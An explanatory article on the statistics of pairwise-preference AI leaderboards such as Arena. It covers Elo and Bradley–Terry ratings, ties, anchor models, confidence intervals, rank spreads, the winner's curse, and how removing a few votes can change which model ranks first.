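# Noise, selection and style effects in pairwise-preference AI leaderboards

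## How does a preference leaderboard turn votes into ratings?

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they like better. Nobody marks the answers right or wrong. A visitor to a website types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor picks a favourite. A statistical procedure then turns many thousands of these votes into one rating per model. The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, a free site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. AI companies cite its rankings widely. The site has published scores for more than three years, and whether they show how fast AI has improved depends on how they are produced.

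Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research collective that built it, started collecting votes on 24 April 2023. About a week later, LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine open models using 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B first at 1,169 points. The founding paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues' *Chatbot Arena* (2024), reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users and set out the statistical methods. The project moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In 2025 the researchers turned it into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena and drew a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. It took its present name in January 2026. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed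 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

People visit the site partly because it gives them free access to expensive models, and the developers of those models take part to get visitors' votes. Chiang and colleagues' conference slides for *Chatbot Arena* list Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as adopters. The company that runs the site now earns money by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses.

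### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The visitor writes a prompt on any subject, and Arena's software draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled A and B. The visitor then votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide may keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The models' names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name.

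Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of answers rather than mark each one out of ten because nobody can hold thousands of strangers to a common marking scheme. Two people might give the same answer a seven and a nine, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

Some models get more battles than others. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, new and leading models may appear more often, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed on the leaderboard. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from battles it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

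### Elo, and why Arena dropped it

Arena's first ratings used the Elo system from chess. Each player has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The 400 is a convention. It means that a player 400 points ahead has ten-to-one odds of winning. After each game both ratings move a little:

new R_A = old R_A + K × (S − E)

Here S is A's actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), E is the result the first formula predicts, and K sets the size of the step. In a copy of Arena's early code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, every model starts at 1,000 and K is 4. So when two models with equal ratings meet, the winner gains 2 points and the loser drops 2. A model gains 3.6 points for beating one rated 400 points higher, and 0.4 for beating one rated 400 points lower.

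When Elo ratings are updated after each vote, the order of the votes affects the result. Suppose two new models play each other 200 times and win 100 games each. If A wins the first hundred and loses the second, it finishes about 160 points behind B. If it loses the first hundred and wins the second, it finishes about 160 points ahead. Favoring recent games makes some sense in chess, where players improve and decline, but the ability of a language model with fixed weights doesn't change. A December 2023 LMSYS update, also titled *Chatbot Arena*, reported that ratings varied considerably under this online method. LMSYS had temporarily dealt with the problem by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results, and then replaced Elo altogether.

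### The Bradley–Terry model

The replacement, the Bradley–Terry model, keeps the Elo curve and throws away the sequence. It gives each competitor one fixed strength and looks at all the battles at once. With a and b for the strengths of models A and B,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The difference a − b is the log-odds of A winning, that is, the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. To find the strengths, one asks which values would have made the recorded votes most probable. In practice a computer maximises the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood:

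sum over all battles of [ y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

where p is the predicted chance that the first model wins and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Statisticians will recognise this as logistic regression.

The fit for two models is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles. The log-likelihood is −69.3 if A's true chance of winning is 50%, −67.3 if it is 60%, and −69.6 if it is 70%. It peaks at exactly 60%, which means odds of 1.5 and a strength gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

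Arena then converts strengths to chess-like points. One unit of log-odds is worth 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 points, so the gap of 0.405 becomes 70 points. (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. That leaves out the ln 10, which the early code builds into the inputs of the regression.) Going the other way, from points to preferences, gives:

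| Gap in points | How often people prefer the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Small differences in rating are easy to overinterpret. On the leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520, and the fifteenth model had 1,493. At those ratings, the leader should win about 51 battles in 100 against the second model and about 55 in 100 against the fifteenth. The published ratings adjust for length and formatting, so these win rates may not hold when the two answers differ in either.

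The rating model is useful when some pairs of AI models have never been compared, because it can predict the result from their other battles. If A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats C in 60 of 100, each gap is about 70 points, so A is rated about 141 points above C. Multiplying the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, gives A a predicted 69% chance of beating C. A leaderboard of 427 models has more than 90,000 possible pairs, and many of its comparisons have to rely on this kind of inference.

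### Ties

Bradley and Terry's formula doesn't allow for ties, so Arena entered each battle twice, counting a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss. "Both are bad" votes also count as ties, so a tie between two excellent answers affects the ratings in the same way as a tie between two useless ones.

The treatment of ties affects the rating gaps. Suppose A wins 40 battles, B wins 20 and 40 end in ties. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, so the score is 60 to 40 and the gap is 70 points. If ties are dropped, the score is 40 to 20 and the gap is 120 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena has also suggested this alternative. Where ties count, a preference rate of 60% means that A's wins plus half the ties make up 60% of battles, not that 60% of voters chose A.

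### The zero point

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating leaves every prediction unchanged. The votes can therefore show that one model leads another by 70 points, but a rating of 1,500 also depends on where someone chooses to set the zero point.

Arena has fixed its rating scale with an anchor model, whose rating it holds at a chosen number while calculating the others relative to it. In the early code the anchor was LLaMA-13B, at 800. By the time Huang and colleagues wrote, it was mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, an open model from the French company Mistral, at 1,114. Mixtral ranked 360th of 427 models in November 2026. Whether such an old model can keep the scale in place is a separate question.

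Ratings from two fits with different zero points are not comparable. The documentation for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, includes a sample run without an anchor in which the top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gets 1,124 points. That is only 10 points more than Mixtral's 1,114 from a fit with a different zero point, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks 265 places higher on the November 2026 leaderboard.

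### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Every rating is an estimate from a finite number of votes, and it would have been different if other visitors had voted or the same visitors had asked other questions. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the ratings that many reruns of the voting would produce under the same conditions. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rating. In roughly 95 of 100 reruns, an interval built this way would contain the rating that unlimited voting would produce.

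In the Arena-Rank sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating has a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of that, 3.3 points, and the interval is 1,124 plus or minus 6.5. Arena long computed its intervals with the bootstrap, which draws new sets of votes at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and refits the ratings to each set. In July 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it switched to a direct formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

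### What the model takes for granted

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. Reading a rating as a measure of how good a model is requires several further assumptions.

The votes should be a representative sample of the people and prompts that the rating is supposed to describe, but Arena's visitors select themselves. In the data up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) judged from the languages and questions in Arena's image chats that most users probably live in North America, Europe and East Asia and work in technical fields. On 100 image battles that experts also judged, they found an agreement of 0.72 between users and experts, excluding ties, against 0.77 among the experts. This suggests that visitors vote carefully, but it doesn't show that they are typical of everyone who uses AI.

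The formula also assumes that strength has one dimension. If A and C from the earlier example actually meet, and A wins only 60 of 100 battles instead of the predicted 69, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results. The best fit shrinks the two neighbouring gaps to 47 points each and predicts 57%, 57% and 63%, each wrong by a few percentage points. If C instead beats A 60 times in 100, as in rock-paper-scissors, all three models get the same rating, which hides the cycle. This could easily happen with chatbots, for example if one writes better code and another better stories. When the formula fits imperfectly, the ratings also depend on which pairs meet most often. Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair, so that the ratings estimate the outcome of a tournament in which every pair meets equally often.

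A chain of comparisons has to connect every model to every other, with wins and losses in both directions, and weighting can't make up for missing battles. If two groups of models never met, all the ratings in one group could move up or down relative to the other without changing the fit. A model that had won every battle would have no finite rating. Arena's policy requires at least one publicly available model in every battle, which connects unreleased models to the rest. Once Arena retires a model, it can't meet models added later, so it can be compared with them only through other models.

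Finally, the models have to stay the same, and so do the mix of voters, their tastes and their prompts. LMSYS ran into this problem as soon as it adopted the new method. It had begun to rate two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately, and the March 2023 version scored 1,201 while the June version scored 1,152. LMSYS listed three possible explanations. People may have preferred the March version, its votes may have come from a different crowd because it had left the site by July, or the gap may have arisen because it had never faced the models that arrived later. To test these, LMSYS put the March version back online. After 1,000 new votes, it was still winning about as often as before.

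## How far can a rating move by chance?

Sampling noise, the part of a rating that would change if the voting were rerun, depends mostly on how many votes a model has. A short calculation gives its approximate size.

### The standard error of a rating

Take a model that fights n battles against opponents of known strength, and leave ties aside for now. If its true chance of winning is p, its share of wins will vary from one rerun to the next with a standard deviation of

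√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, that is 1.6 percentage points. The next step is to convert percentage points into rating points. On the Bradley–Terry curve, a small change in p moves the rating by 173.7/(p(1 − p)) times as much, which comes to about 7 points per percentage point when the two sides are even. Multiplying the two expressions gives

standard error = 173.7 / √( n × p(1 − p) )

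For even matches p(1 − p) is 0.25, and the formula reduces to 347/√n.

| Votes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | ±21.5 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | ±12.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | ±6.8 |
| 27,000 | 2.1 | ±4.1 |
| 72,000 | 1.3 | ±2.5 |

A rating's error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. With few votes, even two copies of one model can get quite different scores. Arena gave this explanation when a model submitted twice scored 1,069 and 1,054.

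Statisticians call p(1 − p) the information in a vote. It is highest when the models are evenly matched and falls as the result becomes easier to predict. It is 0.25 for an even match, 0.18 against an opponent 200 points weaker, and 0.08 against one 400 points weaker. At a 400-point gap, a model therefore needs about three times as many battles as in an even match for the same precision. Chiang and colleagues tried to save votes by choosing the pairs that would most reduce uncertainty about win rates. In their simulation, this method needed 16,400 votes to reach a level of precision in the ratings that random pairing reached with 17,200. The saving was much larger for the win rates of individual pairs (4,400 votes instead of 6,800).

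### Arena's published intervals

The formula can be compared with real intervals. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, gives ratings, intervals and vote counts for 13 text models in the week of 31 August to 6 September 2026. The last column below is 1.96 × 347/√n.

| Model | Rating | Votes | Arena's interval | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
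| Claude Fable 5.1 Max | 1,504 | 2,906 | ±11 | ±12.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1,499 | 3,240 | ±10 | ±12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash High | 1,494 | 5,125 | ±9 | ±9.5 |
| GLM-5.3 Max | 1,482 | 7,668 | ±7 | ±7.8 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1,480 | 13,346 | ±6 | ±5.9 |
| Kimi K3 Max | 1,489 | 18,090 | ±5 | ±5.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 1,492 | 24,064 | ±5 | ±4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 | 27,189 | ±5 | ±4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 High | 1,493 | 35,174 | ±5 | ±3.6 |
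| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 1,502 | 60,103 | ±4 | ±2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,494 | 61,238 | ±4 | ±2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 High | 1,505 | 72,099 | ±4 | ±2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,498 | 76,015 | ±3 | ±2.5 |

The formula works well in the middle of the table, but its intervals are slightly too wide for models with few votes and clearly too narrow for models with many.

Ties can explain the first discrepancy. Arena scores a tie as half a win, which is the expected result for two equal models, so a tied battle adds no scatter. If a share t of battles end in ties, the error is multiplied by √(1 − t). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" votes in Arena's battles from May 2023 to August 2024. Together these would make the intervals about 20% narrower. The vote counts in Arena's tables with and without ties suggest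 that the share was nearer 24% among the leading models in autumn 2026, which narrows the intervals by about 13%. The share may be lower partly because the battles Arena inserts into ordinary chats count only when the visitor picks a winner.

These narrower intervals don't make it easier to tell two models apart, because ties also bring the ratings closer together. For closely matched models, the two effects cancel. When Arena calculates the ratings without ties, the interval for one of Google's cheaper models widens from ±4 to ±6, but the lead of Google's top model over it also grows from 29 points to 36.

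The extra width at high vote counts is harder to explain. Uneven matches widen an interval, but they can't account for all of this width. They would give Claude Opus 4.6 High an interval of ±4 on 72,099 votes only if its typical opponent were about 400 points weaker, which is around the level of Mixtral, the old model that Arena has used as its anchor. How the intervals are calculated probably matters little too, since the bootstrap and the direct formula that replaced it agree closely.

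A more likely cause is that Arena has to estimate the opponents' strengths from the same votes, and errors in those estimates affect the model's own rating. In simulations by Chiang and colleagues, adding models made the intervals wider. The anchor model may contribute too. Every published rating is measured relative to the anchor, so if the calculation allows for uncertainty about the anchor's strength, every interval includes that uncertainty, and more votes for Claude won't remove it.

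Arena gives more weight to battles between pairs that rarely meet, and it acknowledged that this also widens the intervals. The effective number of votes is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If half of a model's votes have a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3, the effective number is 80% of the actual count. Models that have been on the site longer may have met a more varied set of opponents and so have more uneven weights.

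Finally, the rating model has terms for things other than strength, such as the length of an answer. If a model's answers are nearly always long, its strength is hard to separate from the effect of length, and the interval around its rating widens. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms for the battles it inserts into chats. One corrects for a tendency to prefer the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage held by models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

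Most of the published intervals can be reproduced from the sampling error, assuming 24% ties, and a fixed error of 3 points that doesn't shrink with more votes. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. This formula matches 10 of the 13 September intervals to the nearest point and misses the other three by one point each. The 3 points were chosen to fit September, but the formula also matches nine of the first ten intervals in Arena's autumn table. The fit doesn't show what causes the fixed error. If the fixed error comes from the anchor, it moves all the leading models up or down together and doesn't affect the gaps between them.

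### Votes are not independent

The analysis so far assumes that votes are independent of one another. In simulations by Chiang and colleagues, their intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should. But they simulated independent votes from the Bradley–Terry model itself, and real votes are not independent.

In the 1.26 million votes that Chen and colleagues studied, all on pairs of unchanged models, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes. An identifier is a scrambled network address, so it may represent a household or an office rather than one person. A person's fiftieth vote adds less information about the public's taste than a new voter's first, because someone who likes short, blunt answers, for example, will keep favouring the same models.

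Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of votes per voter, averaged over votes so that heavy voters count for more, and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. The effective sample size is the number of votes divided by the design effect.

Suppose a model has 3,000 votes, of which 2,340 come from people who voted on it once and 660 (22%) come from 33 people who voted on it 20 times each. Then m is 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 20, or about 5.2. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.42, so the 3,000 votes are worth about 2,100 independent ones, and the simple formula's interval widens from ±12 to ±15. Both ρ and the number of repeat votes are invented for this example. A heavy user's votes are spread over many models, so the real effect on any one rating could be smaller.

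Votes from the same week can also resemble each other, for example because a news story brings in a different crowd or the site changes for a few days. Chen and colleagues estimated how fast the share of "both are bad" votes rose each month. The standard error of that trend was 0.07 percentage points when they allowed only for similarities among votes on the same pair of models, and 0.18 when they also allowed for shocks common to a whole week. If votes were independent, losing about 85% of the data would increase the standard error by as much.

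That figure shouldn't be applied to ratings, because a trend over time is unusually exposed to weekly shocks, and a week of harsh voters hurts both models in a battle. A shock would move a rating if it favoured one model over another, as a burst of programming questions would in a week when a good coding model is new. Votes from other weeks average out such a shock, but more votes from the same week don't.

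The interval formula that Chiang and colleagues describe treats votes as independent, even when they come from the same voter or the same week. The published intervals are therefore probably too narrow to reflect how much ratings would vary in a rerun with different people. One remedy would be to bootstrap by voter or by week instead of by individual vote.

Arena removes some of the worst repetition. Since July 2025 it has capped the number of votes it keeps on the most common prompts, which it says filters out about 10% of all votes. In September 2025 it also began removing users with statistically odd voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues had earlier tested a detector of this kind on 50 users, half of whom had typed things like "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 offenders. These measures don't exclude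 sincere users who vote every day, and probably shouldn't.

### When the order of the votes mattered

Arena's first ratings had an extra source of noise because online Elo is sensitive to the order of the votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a demonstration from Arena's notebook in which processing the battles in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, tested when the order of battles affects ratings. They simulated 1,000 battles between two models, started both at 1,400 points, and reshuffled the same results many times. The ratings were stable if the better model won at least 60% of its battles. If it won 51%, the two ratings kept crossing, and the weaker model could finish ahead in a single ordering. A larger K, which sets the size of each update, made this instability worse. Human judgments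 showed the same pattern. Flan-T5-XXL, which beat a smaller model from the same family 64 to 36, stayed ahead under every setting, while two versions of Dolly that split their battles 51 to 49 had unstable ratings.

Averaging over at least 100 random orderings largely fixed the problem, but it couldn't correct for too small a K. In one simulation, model A was slightly better than model B, and B was much better than model C. With K at 1, even the average of 100 orderings put B 20 points above A, while with K at 16 it put A first, 7 points above B.

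Every new battle moves an Elo rating, and the steps don't shrink as battles accumulate, so the rating keeps fluctuating around its true value. Against evenly matched opponents of fixed strength, and without ties, the standard deviation of this fluctuation is roughly √(87 × K) points. Arena's early code used K = 4, which gives about 19 points. A Bradley–Terry rating reaches the same uncertainty after about 350 votes, but unlike the Elo rating, it becomes more precise with further votes. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that online scores in general never converge, and they count this as a benefit when the thing being measured changes.

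Switching to the Bradley–Terry model, which ignores the order of the votes, removed this noise and corrected the error bars. Chiang and colleagues explained in December 2023 that Arena's earlier error bars had been too wide. Arena had averaged the ratings over many shuffles, which made them fairly stable, but the error bars still showed the spread of the individual shuffles.

### A new model's first rating

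A model's rating is least certain when it first appears, mainly because it has few votes, and this is also when it gets the most attention. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the simple formula gives an interval of ±21.5, or about ±19 with the recent share of ties. An earlier LMArena policy shortened this period by giving new models five times the normal chance of being drawn until they reached 3,000 votes. Ratings for a single category stay uncertain for longer. In the September figures from IT之家, Muse Spark 1.2 had an interval of ±10 overall but ±20 for coding, where it had only 935 votes.

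The first votes also come from a short and unusual period. Chiang and colleagues observed that voting spiked whenever they introduced new models, so early voters may differ from later ones. The interval doesn't account for this possible difference because it is based only on the votes already cast.

Some first ratings include votes cast before the release, when the model was on the site under an alias. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after the public launch. The September 2026 table included one, Gemini 3.8 Flash High, at 1,494 ±9. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena also lists models that have only been released early on its own site, and these stay preliminary until the official launch.

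Many first ratings are close to later ones. Claude Fable 5.1 Max entered the text leaderboard on 2 September 2026 and was rated 1,504 ±11 that week. On 22 November, Arena rated it 1,502. With an interval that wide, though, its first rating could plausibly have been 1,495 or 1,513 by chance.

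## How certain is it which model ranks first?

A model's rank can be uncertain even when its rating is accurate to within 5 points, because the leading models are often closer together than that. In IT之家's table for 16–22 November 2026, the models in seventh to tenth place had ratings of 1,503, 1,503, 1,503 and 1,501, with intervals from ±3 to ±9. Arena's page for 22 November also had these four models within 2 points, but listed the seventh and eighth in reverse order. With a 2-point gap, people would be expected to prefer the higher-rated model in 50.3% of battles.

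### How many votes it takes to separate two models

If the errors in two ratings are independent, the margin on the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. That week Gemini 4 Carbon's interval was ±10 and Gemini 4 Argon's was ±5, so Carbon's 7-point lead had a margin of about ±11. The votes are compatible with anything from a Carbon lead of 18 points to an Argon lead of 4. A week earlier, when the gap was 4 points, IT之家 had treated the two as joint leaders.

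If two models have n votes each, the simple formula for sampling noise gives a margin of about 962/√n points on the gap between them. Each model would need around 19,000 votes for a 7-point lead to exceed its margin, but Carbon had 4,262. For a 2-point lead, each would need around 230,000. Allowing for ties lowers both requirements by about a quarter. Among the models in seventh to tenth place, Claude Opus 4.6 High had the most votes, with 84,188.

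Models don't always stay in first place long enough to collect that many. According to the Chinese news report *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September 2026 with 1,509 points. Argon passed it four days later with 1,525, and Carbon passed Argon on 29 October with 1,528. A list of leaders would show both changes in the same way, although the first gap was 16 points and the second was 3, well within the margin of error for a new model.

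A model's rank can also change without a change in its rating. Claude Opus 4.6 High fell from sixth to eighth in IT之家's November table because two new models entered above it, though its rating stayed at 1,503.

### Arena's rank spread

Arena used to deal with near-ties by letting models share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several could be first at once. In November 2025, Arena replaced this with two figures. The raw rank is the model's place when all the ratings are sorted, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow:

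best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

The best rank is a new name for the old shared rank. It is the rank a model would have if its true rating were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. The worst rank is the rank it would have in the reverse case.

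Arena's table from mid-November 2026, just before Gemini 4 Neon joined it, includes these entries:

| Raw rank | Model | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon High | 1,526 ±10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon High | 1,522 ±5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder Max | 1,511 ±6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 High | 1,507 ±6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 Max | 1,502 ±5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
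| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro Max | 1,485 ±10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

Carbon's interval runs from 1,516 to 1,536. No other model's interval starts above 1,536, so Carbon's best rank is 1. The only other intervals that end above 1,516 are Argon's, at 1,527, and Muse Wonder's, at 1,517, so Carbon's worst rank is 3. Further down, where scores are closer together, the spread between best and worst rank gets very wide. One Google model in 21st place had a spread of 13–31, even with 132,181 votes and an interval of ±3.

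The rank spread is easy to compute and much better than a bare rank, but it's rough. It can be too cautious. Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 points, with a margin of about ±12, so a direct test of the pair would separate them. But their intervals overlap by a point, so the spread still allows Muse Wonder to be first. The spread can also be not cautious enough, because each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. Among 427 models, about 21 intervals should miss even if Arena calculates them perfectly. The spread has no stated probability of containing the true rank.

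Arena also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a very generous definition. Carbon (1–3) and Claude Opus 5.5 (3–10) would count as tied because either could be third, though they can't both be. Carbon's whole score interval lies above Claude Opus 5.5's, so by that measure Carbon is the better model.

### Picking the leader after seeing the scores

The calculation for Carbon and Argon assumes the pair was chosen in advance, but Carbon was chosen because its rating came out highest. Any of several hundred models could have ranked first, and a model is more likely to do so if it has been lucky with its votes. Statisticians call this a post-selection problem, and they call the resulting overestimate of the leader's rating the winner's curse.

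Suppose several models are equally good, and each rating is right on average with a standard error of 5 points. The highest rating will still be too high on average, by about 3 points with two models, 5 with four and 8 with ten. This error comes from picking the highest rating, so the leader's own confidence interval doesn't account for it.

Models with few votes are the most likely to rank first by chance. If a new model with a standard error of 5 points joins nine equally good ones with standard errors of 2, it will finish first more than a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth if all ten had the same standard error. It will finish last just as often. Carbon had the widest interval in IT之家's top ten.

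The ratings from autumn 2026 fell, as expected. Arena's 22 November ratings for Claude Opus 5.5, Argon, Carbon and Muse Wonder were 1 to 5 points below the debut ratings that 杨 gives. Gemini 4 Neon went from 1,518 in Arena's 18 November snapshot to 1,512 four days later, although its label also changed from "High" to "xHigh". I doubt that early luck explains all of these drops, because Claude Opus 4.6 High, which already had over 72,000 votes in early September, also slipped from 1,505 to 1,503 over the same autumn.

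Benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong provide better evidence. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Two models shared the lead at 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew random sets of about 270 tasks and ranked the models again. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third model did so in 26.4%. The test couldn't settle the order within a leading group of 13 models. The draws were smaller than the full benchmark because resampling at full size handles near-ties badly, so the ranks varied somewhat more than they would in a rerun with 500 tasks.

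Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had inflated the leaders' score by 0.9 percentage points. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measures how often the reported winner is really the best model. It used simulated data, where the true best model is known, matched to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranked open models by their accuracy on tests. Under fresh draws of prompts, the reported winner was the best model 0–58% of the time. This counts a winner as wrong even if it is only slightly worse than the best model, so a low figure may reflect many near-ties rather than winners that were much worse.

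The paper's remedy is to report a set of plausible winners, using a method called multiple comparisons with the best. The method draws prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the models' scores on each prompt together, because a hard prompt lowers every score at once and is weak evidence about the differences between models. It then finds a margin wide enough to cover the errors in all the comparisons simultaneously, and keeps each model that scores within that margin of the best. The set should contain the true best model in at least 95% of cases. It did so on six simulated leaderboard tasks, with sets of 8 to 35 models.

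The paper also simulated Chatbot Arena and found that rankings from pairwise votes were similarly unstable. On the real site, the number of plausible winners depends on how close the leaders are. The published intervals allow a rough estimate for November 2026. If the errors are independent, and a lead has to exceed about 2.7 standard errors to allow for 14 rivals, the plausible winners are the three leading Gemini 4 models and perhaps Muse Wonder, which is right at the threshold. Arena therefore had fewer plausible winners than the simulated benchmarks, but it still had no clear winner.

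### Removing a few votes

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every combination is impractical because their Arena dataset has 57,477 votes, which makes 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes to remove, and each removal requires a new fit.

They instead estimated the effect of each vote from a single fit. If the opponents' ratings stay fixed, removing one battle changes a model's rating by roughly

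−173.7 × (S − E) / I

where S and E are the actual and predicted results, as in the Elo formula, and I is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's battles. A surprising result therefore has more influence than an expected one. Take a model with 3,000 evenly matched battles, so that I is 750. Removing a loss to an equal opponent raises its rating by 0.12 points. Removing a loss in a battle it had a 95% chance of winning raises it by 0.22.

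The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and pick a leader and a challenger, starting with the closest pair.
2. Calculate an influence score for each vote, which estimates how much its removal would change the gap between them.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the model again without those votes and check whether the order has really changed.

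The refit checks each reported change of leader with a full calculation, so there are no false alarms. The search can still miss cases, especially when several votes matter together but none stands out alone, so failing to find a small set of votes doesn't prove that the ranking is stable.

| Data | Comparisons | Removals that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
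| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (image chats) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive Arena votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost once to Vicuna-13B and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, both much weaker models. With those votes removed, it moved past GPT-4-1106-preview. One voter had asked how to make installable Python classes, and the other had asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it picked GPT-4-0125-preview's answer both times. The voters may have been careless, or may have liked a shorter or simpler answer.

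MT-bench's ranking looks much more robust. The benchmark has 80 carefully designed questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and better questions explain the difference. They may be right, but MT-bench also has only six models, which leaves fewer chances of a near-tie at the top. The basketball result suggests that a ranking can be fragile even without careless voting, since votes don't decide who wins a basketball game.

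### What a worst-case removal shows

Two votes can change the leader only if the leader is barely ahead. In the example with 3,000 battles, removing two surprising losses moves a rating by less than half a point. Huang and colleagues tested the role of near-ties by deleting every battle involving the second-placed model. They then had to remove 38 votes to change the leader, and 63 after deleting the second- to fifth-placed models.

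The result comes from searching for the most damaging votes, whereas sampling noise adds and removes votes regardless of their effect. It doesn't mean that ratings are typically far off, or that two odd votes could move a model from tenth place to first. Huang and colleagues also deleted a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77 runs. When they deleted a random 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of runs. In all eight other datasets, deleting a random 1% never changed the leader.

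These random deletions also give an estimate of how close the race was. Deleting a random 1% of votes moves a rating gap by about a tenth of its standard error. Since this changed the leader in 23% of runs, the gap itself must be only about 7% of a standard error. The same calculation for the runs with 0.1% deleted gives about 6%. The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, and an ordinary confidence interval for the gap would have shown it.

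Allowing for uncertainty makes first place more stable, but not completely stable. With Arena's old interval-based ranks, it took 29 removals instead of two to change which models shared first place. Because overlapping intervals define that group, a model whose interval only just overlaps, or only just fails to, may leave or join it after a small change in the data.

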